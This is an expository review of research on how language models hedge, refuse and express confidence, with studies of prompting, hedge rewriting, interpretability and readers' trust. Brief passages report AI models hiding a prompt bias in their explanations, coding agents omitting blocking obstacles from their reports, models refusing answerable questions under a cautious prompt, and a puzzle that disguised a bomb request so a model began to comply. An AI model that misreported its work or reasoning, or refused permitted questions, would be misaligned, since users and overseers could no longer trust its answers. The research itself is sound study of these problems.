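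The method that gives *MetaFaith* its name produces longer prompts, based on the idea of metacognition. The researchers wrote a "master prompt" describing a strategy and gave it to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each of which wrote ten system prompts. The tested model received one of these prompts together with a plain request to express uncertainty. There were three strategies:

- The model reflects on its confidence in intermediate "meta-thoughts" before it answers.
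- The prompt describes the model as having high metacognitive sensitivity, which roughly means that it can tell when it is likely to be right.
- The prompt combines that description with examples of hedging language.

The combined strategy worked best in preliminary tests, so the main results use it. Average faithfulness was up to 0.30 higher than with no instruction and up to 0.24 higher than with the plain request. The largest relative improvement was 61%. The twenty versions of the prompt gave nearly the same results, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular wording. People preferred MetaFaith's responses to those from the plain request in 83% of comparisons.

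It is less clear that the talk of metacognition is responsible. The preprint separates the two parts of the combined prompt on PopQA. These are the scores with GPT-4o's prompts, and Claude's gave results within 0.02 of them:

| Model | Plain request | Hedge examples only | Description only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
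| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Hedge examples alone produced about half the full gain for Gemini and more than four fifths for Llama. The description helps, but much of the improvement seems to come from giving the model hedges to use. According to the published version, prompts without the metacognitive part produced no systematic gains, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

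A bigger worry is that none of these scores is above 0.75, which a model can get by hedging fifty-fifty on every answer. Much of the improvement could come from the prompt making the model hedge more on everything. Liu and Cohan later found that a prompt of this kind made the meanings of different hedges more similar, which supports this explanation. Knowing how closely decisiveness followed confidence from one answer to the next would be useful.

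The reported loss of accuracy with MetaFaith is small, but it is measured against the plain request, which also lowers accuracy. Models declined about 1% of questions with no instruction, about 7% with the plain request and about 2% with MetaFaith. Some of the questions a model declined under the plain request were ones it had answered correctly without it. MetaFaith mostly avoids this by getting the model to hedge its answer instead of withholding it.

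### Side effects of other instructions

An instruction about wording can change which questions a model answers, as the plain request did. Instructions that don't mention uncertainty can also have this effect. In 2025, the AI testing company Giskard reported that asking for concise answers made most of the chatbots it tested less reliable on facts, by up to 20%. A short answer leaves little room to explain that a question rests on a false premise. Giskard also found that chatbots were less willing to correct a false claim when the user stated it confidently.

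Instructions that should make a model more careful can make it sound more certain. *MetaFaith* tested a technique called Fact-and-Reflection, in which the model lists relevant facts and reflects on them before giving its confidence. With this technique, GPT-5-mini's faithfulness on PopQA fell from 0.51 to 0.22. The reflection led the model to explain its answer, and explanations tend to sound decisive. Part of the fall, however, came from the measurement. The technique estimates confidence in its own way, so the score compared the model's wording with a different confidence estimate.

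Personas are also unpredictable. *MetaFaith* added twelve more elaborate instructions to the plain request and tested them on five models. Here are five of them, with faithfulness averaged over three sets of factual questions:

| Addition to the plain request | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
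| A persona | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Personality traits | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| A metaphor | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Sample answers | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| Answer, then revise | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Giving the model personality traits lowered the score for Gemini and GPT-4o mini and raised it for Qwen. Sample answers raised it for every model except the smaller Llama. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the models are now old. Still, a developer who tuned a prompt on one model and then switched to another could easily have lowered the score. MetaFaith's own prompts were more consistent and improved on the plain request in every model tested.

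Instructions can also reduce a specific fault. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two of its tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Leaving out an obstacle, much like leaving out a hedge, makes the result seem more reliable than it is. OpenAI says that instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

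This is narrower than asking for calibrated hedges, because the agent has already run into the missing file and only has to report what is in its record of the task. A model that is unsure of a date has no such event to report. The added instructions are part of Codex, not the model, so a company that builds its own agent on GPT-6.2 may need to write similar ones.

### Rewriting the finished answer

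A developer who doesn't trust a model's own hedges can have them chosen outside the model. In the RLMF method, another model turns trained confidence scores into hedges. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without training the original model.

Their system needs a lexicon of hedges that records how confident each one sounds. They asked large models for expressions ranging from "my random guess is" to "without a doubt". For each expression, GPT-OSS-20B wrote up to twenty sentences based on statements that nobody could check, such as "The neighbour is home." Three small models then each rated every sentence three times for how confident it sounded. Using uncheckable statements makes it harder for the raters to be swayed by whether a claim is true.

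Each hedge gets up to 180 ratings, which Yeh and colleagues summarise as a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1. Its mean measures how confident the hedge sounds on average, and its concentration measures how closely the ratings agree. Two hedges can have the same mean of 0.6 even if readers agree about one and differ widely about the other.

With the lexicon ready, the system handles each question as follows:

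1. The original model answers twenty times. Another model groups the answers by meaning, and the system keeps one answer from the largest group.
2. The system estimates confidence. The signal that worked best was the share of answers in the largest group. If 18 of the 20 agree, the mean is 0.9.
3. It corrects for overconfidence, using questions with known answers.
4. It shortlists the thirty hedges whose means are nearest to the corrected confidence, then picks the five whose whole distributions are the closest match.
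5. GPT-OSS-20B rewrites the answer to match those five hedges while keeping its meaning.

The correction in step 3 is called Platt scaling. It converts the mean *μ* into a new mean *μ*′ using the formula

logit(*μ*′) = *w* × logit(*μ*) + *b*,

where logit(*μ*) is ln(*μ*/(1 − *μ*)), and *w* and *b* are numbers fitted to the questions with known answers. Suppose that *w* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.5. A mean of 0.9 has a logit of about 2.2, which becomes 0.6, and the corrected mean is about 0.65. An answer that the model gave 18 times out of 20 would then get a hedge such as "probably" rather than none.

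Yeh and colleagues tested this on five open models and three datasets. They fitted the correction on 30% of each dataset and tested it on the rest. The table gives averages over the five models, using agreement among answers as the signal. "Told to hedge" means the original model was instructed to hedge exactly when it was unsure.

| Dataset | Calibration error: plain | Told to hedge | Rewritten | AUROC: plain | Told to hedge | Rewritten |
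|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Rewriting cut the calibration error by about half or more, while the instruction barely changed it on two of the three datasets. The lexicon contributed to this reduction. When the rewriting model received the corrected distribution but chose its own hedges, calibration was worse and the wording followed the signal less closely. The correction also helped when fitted on one dataset and applied to another, though by varying amounts.

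They also report that another measure, Faithfulness Divergence, fell by 66% on SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA and by 22% on MMLU. Despite its name, this measure compares how sure an answer sounds with whether it is right, not with the model's intrinsic confidence. It is largest when the raters agree that a wrong answer sounds sure.

The improvement in discrimination is much smaller. With an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.66, a reader who trusted the surer-sounding answers would still often pick wrong ones. Calibration is easier to improve here. On SQuAD 2.0, the models were right 56% of the time but sounded 84% sure, so making every answer sound 56% sure would remove most of the calibration error without helping readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

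The weak confidence signal is a bigger obstacle than the rewriting. The confidence that raters heard in the rewritten answers had a correlation above 0.9 with the corrected signal, so the rewriting conveyed most of it. But agreement among answers, the source of that signal, had an AUROC of only about 0.65 on each dataset before any rewriting. Platt scaling can't raise the AUROC, since it normally leaves the answers in the same order.

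These results also depend on ratings from models instead of people. The three small models that rated the lexicon also rated the rewritten answers, so the system chose hedges that the same models had already scored. Their ratings agreed well with human ratings on Tao and colleagues' collection of hedged sentences, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but the models' instructions included examples of human ratings from the same research. Yeh and colleagues didn't test whether people reading the rewritten answers would make better decisions.

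The method also requires a lot of computation for a chatbot that has to respond quickly, because the best signal depends on generating twenty answers to every question. A developer could instead use word probabilities from a single answer, but Yeh and colleagues' word-probability signal still drew on repeated answers and was generally less effective.

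## Different causes behind the same words

Systems that score or rewrite hedges treat each one as a statement about the model's confidence, but a chatbot can produce the same words for other reasons. Suppose a tenant asks, "Can my landlord keep my deposit?" One chatbot responds, "Your landlord may be able to keep it, but it depends." Another responds, "I'm sorry, but I can't answer that." Any of these causes could produce either response:

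| Cause | What may have happened | What the tenant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The model never learned the local law | Look up the law, or paste it into the chat |
| Ambiguous question | The answer depends on the country and the landlord's reason | Add the details and ask again |
| Contested subject | Courts disagree about what counts as normal wear | Ask what each side argues |
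| Safety rule | The developer forbids advice on individual cases | Ask about the law in general, or go to an advice service |
| Caution about liability | The developer wants a warning on anything legal | Disregard the warning when judging the answer, but check the answer if the sum is large |
| Politeness | The model is avoiding bad news | Ask for a blunt answer |
| Learned habit | The model hedges or declines whenever a question sounds legal | Reword the question, and trust a hedged answer no less than a plain one |

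Users who mistake one cause for another can waste money. For example, a chatbot may hedge because a tenant's question doesn't say which country they live in. If the tenant thinks the chatbot doesn't know the answer, they may pay a lawyer when naming the country would have been enough.

Asking the chatbot why it hedged sometimes helps. An answer like "I'd need to know which country you live in" is useful whatever caused the hedge. But the chatbot's explanation may not describe the real cause. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which something in the prompt biased models' answers. When asked to explain their answers, the models mostly gave other reasons and didn't mention the bias.

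### Several causes at once

People hedge more when they discuss serious consequences, such as those of a bad financial decision. Hedging also limits the blame if they turn out to be wrong. Ulmer and colleagues, who review this research, found that chatbots' expressions of confidence vary with the subject and the social role in the prompt. They asked six commercial chatbots 100 questions from each of several subject areas, and the mix of words and percentages in the responses differed widely between subjects and between models. Expressions that were common in public text collections also tended to be common in the responses, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53.

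Those correlations are consistent with a learned habit, but Ulmer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had trained on those collections, and some subjects may have been harder than others.

A cautious prompt can make a model refuse questions it would have answered correctly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then was given them again with an option to abstain. The second prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all had one.

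GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its correct answers fell from 63.7% to 30.0% of all questions, and its wrong ones from 36.3% to 13.4%. It lost about 34 correct answers per 100 questions while avoiding 23 errors, so its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

The chatbot's confidence influenced which questions it declined about ten times as much as the question's difficulty, its topic and phrasing, or how easily a search could find relevant text. But a statistical model based on confidence alone fitted the refusals poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect fit.

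The exact wording of an instruction also affects how often a model abstains. When Gemma 3 27B was told to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, it abstained on under 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. With thirteen of twenty paraphrases of that instruction, it abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

A chatbot may end every legal answer with "consult a lawyer", however confident it is. Like any constant hedge, the disclaimer then doesn't show how confident the chatbot is. Researchers could test for this by comparing how often the disclaimer appears at each level of intrinsic confidence, using questions on the same subject. A constant rate would suggest that the disclaimer comes from a rule or a habit rather than from uncertainty.

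### A "can't answer" signal that is on by default

Chatbots can use the same opening words when they decline to answer because they don't know something and when they refuse a harmful request. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, often began both kinds of response with "I apologize". It did so when asked which sport an unknown person plays, and it had learned during fine-tuning to open refusals of harmful requests the same way.

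In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what happened inside the model in such cases. They broke its internal activity into "features", patterns that tend to appear with a particular concept, and mapped how features strengthened or weakened one another as the model produced a response.

When the model was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, one group of features pushed it towards naming a sport. Another group, associated with being unable to answer, pushed harder towards an apology. This second group was active by default whenever a user addressed the assistant. When the model was asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people and known answers suppressed the second group, and the model answered "Basketball".

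The researchers tested this account by changing the features directly. When they strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, and sometimes chess. When they weakened those features on the Jordan question, it sometimes responded with words such as "Hypothetical".

The same mechanism could misfire. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the features for familiar names and known answers were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without this intervention when asked about a less famous researcher. The model seems to have recognised Karpathy's name without knowing his papers, much as a fine-tuned model might learn to hedge only on rare names. A model may therefore answer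 without hedging just because it recognises a name.

Safety refusals depended on other features, which respond to harmful requests. In one test, a puzzle disguised a request for instructions to make a bomb, and the model began to comply. Strengthening features for the word "bomb" raised the chance of a refusal to only about 6%, but strengthening a feature for *making* a bomb could produce an immediate refusal. A single prompt is weak evidence, but if other refusals work like this, a model that won't explain how to kill weeds has probably misjudged the whole request, not just reacted to the word "kill".

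The account of the "can't answer" features is also incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. Many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity.

Earlier work supports the part about familiar names. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2025) found internal signals for whether a model recognises a person or thing. Changing these signals could make a chat model refuse questions about things it recognised, or invent details about things it didn't. The researchers found the signals with a tool trained on the pretrained version of the model, so fine-tuning probably put an existing signal to a new use.

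### An internal direction for doubtful wording

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, looked for whatever controls how doubtful an answer sounds. They gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters short factual questions, and a larger model rated the doubt in each answer. They then took the models' internal activity at the end of each question and calculated

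direction = average activity before doubtful answers − average activity before certain answers.

Adding this direction to a model's activity made its wording more doubtful, and subtracting it made the wording more certain. A direction calculated from one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

Ji and colleagues compared the doubt in the wording with semantic entropy, a measure of how widely a model's repeated answers differ in meaning. The two were only weakly related, with an average correlation of 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B:

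| Questions | Refused | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 5% | 0.59 |
| Natural Questions | 9% | 0.38 |
| PopQA | 43% | 0.05 |

Refusals may explain part of this weak relation. If a model responds "I don't know" every time, its wording expresses maximum uncertainty, but its semantic entropy is low because all the responses mean the same thing. The correlation was lowest where refusals were most common, and the Qwen model showed the same pattern.

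They then used the direction to correct the wording. When a detector predicted a false answer, they added the direction in proportion to the gap between semantic entropy and expressed doubt. Llama's confident errors fell from 32.4% of questions to 22.3%, while its correct answers fell only from 48.5% to 46.4%. But only 3.4 points of that ten-point drop were errors that were now hedged. Most of the rest became refusals, which rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, so the direction evidently doesn't separate hedging from abstaining.

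Random directions of similar strength also reduced confident errors. On Natural Questions, Llama's rate fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random directions and to 26.2% with the real direction. On TriviaQA, random directions achieved most of the reduction, lowering the rate from 23.3% to 20.1%, compared with 19.0% for the real direction.

This shows that a model has an internal direction that controls doubtful wording, but not what activates it in ordinary use. Ji and colleagues leave open whether ambiguous questions, controversial topics, ethical dilemmas and ignorance all act through the same direction. If they do, nobody could identify the cause of a hedge by reading that direction alone. The tests used only short factual questions, so they don't show whether the direction also controls medical or legal disclaimers.

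### Changing the model's confidence

Researchers can test whether a hedge depends on the model's inner state or copies a style by changing an internal confidence signal and checking whether the wording changes too. They have to identify that signal without using the wording. Otherwise, they may only be increasing or decreasing the hedging directly.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers pushed Gemma 3 27B's internal activity towards low or high confidence while it responded to 500 multiple-choice questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of the questions when pushed furthest towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when pushed furthest towards high confidence.

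The effect is large, but part of it may come from the method. The researchers found the direction by comparing questions by how much more probability the model gave to its best answer than to the option to abstain, so the direction already contained some of the tendency to abstain that it was supposed to explain.

A follow-up avoids this problem by measuring confidence before offering the model the option to abstain. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to an imaginary user or respond "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

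That difference alone doesn't prove much, because if a model estimates its chance of being right and later abstains when the estimate is low, the estimate will predict its choices better than it predicts the truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that could be explained by word probabilities, which were the best available guide to correctness in the models that didn't reason before answering. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

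Internal activity showed a similar split. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe of the activity just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Before the answer, the AUROC for predicting the choice was 0.68, so the question's topic and wording can't explain most of the signal.

Kumaran then changed Gemma 4's activity along a direction specific to its confidence ratings, excluding the part shared with word probabilities. Pushing the activity towards low confidence made the model abstain more. Pushing it towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model already abstained on only about 15% of questions.

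These ratings and abstentions depend on something inside the model, so they don't look like copied style. But that internal state is closer to a tendency to stick with an answer than to an estimate of whether the answer is right. Kumaran suggests that training may reward signals that regulate caution without tying those signals to correctness, but the experiments don't test this.

Removing the cautionary sentence from the prompt also lowered abstention overall, so the same internal state can lead to different responses under different instructions.

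The main limit is that the models chose from a scale or between two options, while an ordinary hedge is part of a sentence. In their earlier work on Gemma 3, Kumaran and colleagues checked that their confidence directions hadn't simply picked up hedging words, and found none in the answers they used. This makes it more likely that the directions represent confidence, but it doesn't show how much the same state affects the use of "probably" in a long response.

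### Can a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

Another test doesn't require access to a model's internal activity. Researchers train model A to predict its own behaviour and model B to predict A's behaviour from the same record. If A predicts itself better than B does, it may be using information that B doesn't have. To study hedging, researchers could have both models predict whether A's answers will agree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. If B did as well as A, then A's hedges might rely on clues in the question itself, such as an obscure name.

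Tests of this kind have given conflicting results. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an early one in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model could. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and each other, and in both cases the other model predicted just as well as the model itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behaviour helped predict that behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger. This advantage could come partly from the model's access to its own written reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which don't write out such reasoning, also showed the advantage.

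Even when a model clearly predicts its own behaviour better than another model does, the result is hard to interpret. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses evidence that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and every model is most similar to itself. To account for this, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares each model with one that has nearly identical knowledge. On questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical, the models' judgements matched their own word probabilities no better than they matched those of similar models.

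*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) uses another control. A model writes a sentence and then judges how random its word choice was set to be. The same model and a different one also make this judgement from the prompt and sentence alone. To test hedging the same way, researchers could show a new copy of the chatbot only the question and the answer, and ask how likely the original was to change its answer. If the copy predicted this as well as the original did, the original's judgement wouldn't be evidence that it has special access to its own doubt.

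### Hesitation as a performance

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, tries to distinguish real from performed hesitancy using only the text. "Genuine" markers include "may", "probably" and phrases that name the evidence, such as "judging by the biopsy results". "Performed" markers, such as "deeply nuanced" or "it depends on how one defines causation", suggest difficulty without specifying what is uncertain.

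Bakhshi compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four chatbots, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A language model labelled the markers.

| Writers | Genuine markers per sentence | Performed markers per sentence | Essays that leave the question open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.283 | 0.057 | 3% |
| Non-experts | 0.182 | 0.058 | 8% |
| Chatbots | 0.242 | 0.114 | 24% |

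The chatbots used performed markers at twice the human rate, or about twelve in an average essay of 105 sentences. The four chatbots didn't differ significantly from one another. Bakhshi takes this as a sign that the pattern is common to language models, but two of the groups had only 12 and 13 essays, too few to detect moderate differences.

The chatbots' prompt is a bigger problem because it included instructions to acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty", which the human writers didn't get. Bakhshi argues that these instructions probably reduced performed hesitancy, so the true difference may be larger. But they could just as easily have encouraged phrases like "this remains an open question". Bakhshi also didn't formally check the labels against human judgement.

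One of the study's summary measures is also misleading. It divides the rate of genuine markers by one plus the rate of performed markers, and Bakhshi takes any value below 1 to mean that performed markers outnumber genuine ones. Experts score only 0.27, but dividing their average rates directly gives about five genuine markers for every performed one. The same calculation gives about 3.1 for non-experts and 2.1 for chatbots. This ranks chatbots last, whereas the published measure ranks them between the two human groups.

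More fundamentally, the study doesn't measure confidence. It classifies "probably" as genuine even if the model would give the same answer every time, and "it depends" as performed even if the model's answers vary. It therefore shows a difference in style, but doesn't show that the chatbots had no doubt when they wrote the "performed" phrases. To test that, researchers would have to compare each kind of marker with how consistently the model answers the same question, or see which kind changes when they alter an internal confidence signal.

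Bakhshi's distinction can still help someone decide what to do next. Whatever the model's inner state, a tenant can learn what to find out from "It depends on whether the damage counts as normal wear", but not from "This is a complex area of law".

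## How people read hedges and refusals

A hedge that matches a model's doubt exactly can still mislead readers who take it to express more or less doubt. American intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when their report called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, meant a chance of about 65%, but the colleagues who had agreed to the wording meant anything from 20% to 80%.

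Kent's 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* proposed fixing the meaning of such phrases. It contrasted "poets", who preferred to describe likelihood in prose, with "mathematicians", who preferred odds, and suggested a scale that both could use. These are four of its seven phrases:

| Phrase | Kent's figure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 63–87% |
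| Chances about even | 50% | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 20–40% |

Intelligence agencies liked the idea but didn't adopt it. Organisations that later defined probability words for themselves chose different meanings. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has used "likely" for a chance above 66%, while the US National Intelligence Council has used it for any chance above 50%.

People without an official scale still agree to some extent. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) reports that people, taken as a population, broadly agree on which numbers go with which phrases, and that most of the language models it tested put the phrases in a similar order. But averages can hide large differences between individual readers. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people relied on an answer, depending on how it began:

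| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

People mostly agreed about the phrases at either end, but were split almost evenly on "I'm pretty sure". The share of people persuaded was 32 percentage points higher for "Pretty confident", which means much the same. Every figure is a multiple of 4%, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so some of that gap may be due to chance.

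### One phrase, many probabilities

Converting "likely" to a single number such as 70% hides these differences between readers. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025) propose treating each phrase as a distribution instead, as Yeh and colleagues' lexicon does for hedges. A distribution can reflect both the range one person may mean by a phrase, such as 80% to 100% for "high confidence", and the differences in how other people understand it. The paper's example for "maybe" is a curve centred on 50%, with the middle 80% of its area between about 20% and 80%.

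Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, calls every answer "likely", and gets 70 right. Reader A takes "likely" to mean 50–70% and expects about 60 right answers, while reader B takes it to mean 70–90% and expects about 80. A researcher who converts the word to the average of these interpretations, 70%, will find the chatbot perfectly calibrated. If the researcher instead treats "likely" as a uniform distribution from 50% to 90%, the average distance from the chatbot's actual accuracy of 70% is 10 percentage points, so the calibration error is 0.10 rather than 0.

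The two readers may also act differently. At *L* = 3, a reader should accept only answers that are more than 75% likely to be right. Reader A looks the answers up, but Reader B accepts them and loses an average of 0.2 points per answer.

Writers can't shift a phrase's meaning by a few percentage points, so Wang and colleagues correct poor calibration by swapping phrases. Under their method, an overconfident writer might replace "likely" with "maybe" 30% of the time. They tried it on 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, treating the more detailed CT reports as the truth, and found that calibration varied considerably between radiologists and between diseases. They took the phrases' meanings from a survey of radiologists, so patients may understand the same report differently.

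### Hedges on medical answers

How people interpret hedges is a separate question from whether hedges help them make better decisions. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four of them right and four wrong.

One group saw answers without hedges. For two other groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems"). The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so the hedges didn't indicate which answers were wrong. A fourth group had no AI.

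| | Plain answers | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Correct, all questions | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33% | 48% | 40% | 65% |
| Willingness to use the AI, out of 5 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. Even with first-person hedges, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

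An exploratory comparison within the groups suggests that first-person hedges made people warier of the whole system, while people who saw impersonal hedges reacted mainly to the hedged answers. When the AI was wrong and didn't hedge, people in the first-person group still answered correctly 44% of the time, compared with 33% in both the impersonal group and the group that never saw a hedge. When the AI was wrong but hedged, people in the impersonal group answered correctly 48% of the time.

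Random hedges could help here because the AI was wrong half the time. In the impersonal group, a hedge on a correct answer lowered people's accuracy from 95% to 83%. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, adding an impersonal hedge to a random answer would lower their accuracy by about 9 percentage points on average. For hedges from a more accurate chatbot to help, they have to be targeted at answers that are likely to be wrong.

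As the last row of the table shows, the hedges that helped people most also made them less willing to use the system. One participant complained that it was "very non-committal". This gives companies a commercial reason to avoid hedging, in addition to the bias in reward models.

Kim and colleagues also asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the system used them. A majority, 102, thought it could not answer the question, for example because it had found conflicting information. A few suspected that it hedged to avoid liability or seem more human, or that its developers had restricted medical advice. People who suspect this have less reason to check a hedged answer.

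### What models know and what readers think they know

When a chatbot doesn't hedge, readers have to judge its answers by other features of the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much information gets lost this way. The study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025), involved 301 people and three models that are now old: GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o.

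In the first experiment, 122 people each read answers to 40 questions, with the models' default explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence, calculated from word probabilities, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The readers' estimates had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than chance. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

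The second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure" or similar wording, and readers' confidence rose with each step. Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and the statement of confidence.

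Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a chatbot that matched its wording to its internal confidence. They kept only the estimates from cases where the two happened to match, such as an "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. Readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. Nobody used such a chatbot, though, and people might trust its hedges more after seeing that they were reliable.

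People judged the model better when its wording matched its confidence, but their own answers were no more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose an answer after seeing the model's and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study could search the internet, but these participants had only their own knowledge to check the answer against, which limits how much a warning can help.

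### Hedges in other languages

Japanese speakers routinely soften their statements, while German and Mandarin speakers tend to use more expressions of certainty. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested whether models follow these habits and how readers respond. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, with sample answers that expressed different levels of certainty.

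The models largely followed the habits of each language. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak ones such as "I think", while in Mandarin 80% were strong. Its strongly worded answers were wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin. GPT-4o's lower accuracy in Mandarin may explain part of that difference.

To test whether the extra hedging in Japanese protects readers, Rathi and colleagues showed bilingual people difficult geography questions in both English and their other language. Each question came with only the beginning of a response, such as "I think it's…", and participants chose whether to rely on the response or look up the answer. Japanese speakers were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than its English translation. Rathi and colleagues conclude that this cancels out the benefit of the extra hedges.

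Comparing each person with themselves rules out differences between groups of participants as an explanation. But because participants didn't see the answer, they had little to judge by except the wording, so hedges may have less influence in ordinary conversations. The result fits the idea that readers learn how common hedges are and discount them accordingly. If so, developers can't calibrate hedges in English and just translate them into other languages.

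### Confidence labels

A chatbot's interface can also display confidence separately from the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this in *When Should I Trust This?*, research partly carried out at Meta. In their experiment, the largest described here, 5,151 American AI users each saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one, which for the drug was a starting dose five times too high.

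Some screenshots had no indicator, and others had only icons for sources. The rest showed high or low confidence through a label, a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence about whether sources agreed. As in Kim and colleagues' study, the confidence level was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

People who saw an expression of confidence rated accuracy at an average of 3.77 out of 5 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62. The expressed confidence, which was arbitrary, therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did, and neither affected them much.

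The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct and asked for a final impression. The type of indicator no longer had a significant effect on trust, but correctness did, with a gap of 1.9 standard deviations between right and wrong answers. Before the reveal, the largest significant difference between indicators had been about 0.16 standard deviations.

Unsurprisingly, the effect disappeared once people knew the answer, since they no longer needed a confidence label. The small effect beforehand is more discouraging, because that is when a label is supposed to help. But people saw only one example each, so they couldn't learn whether the chatbot's confidence matched its accuracy.

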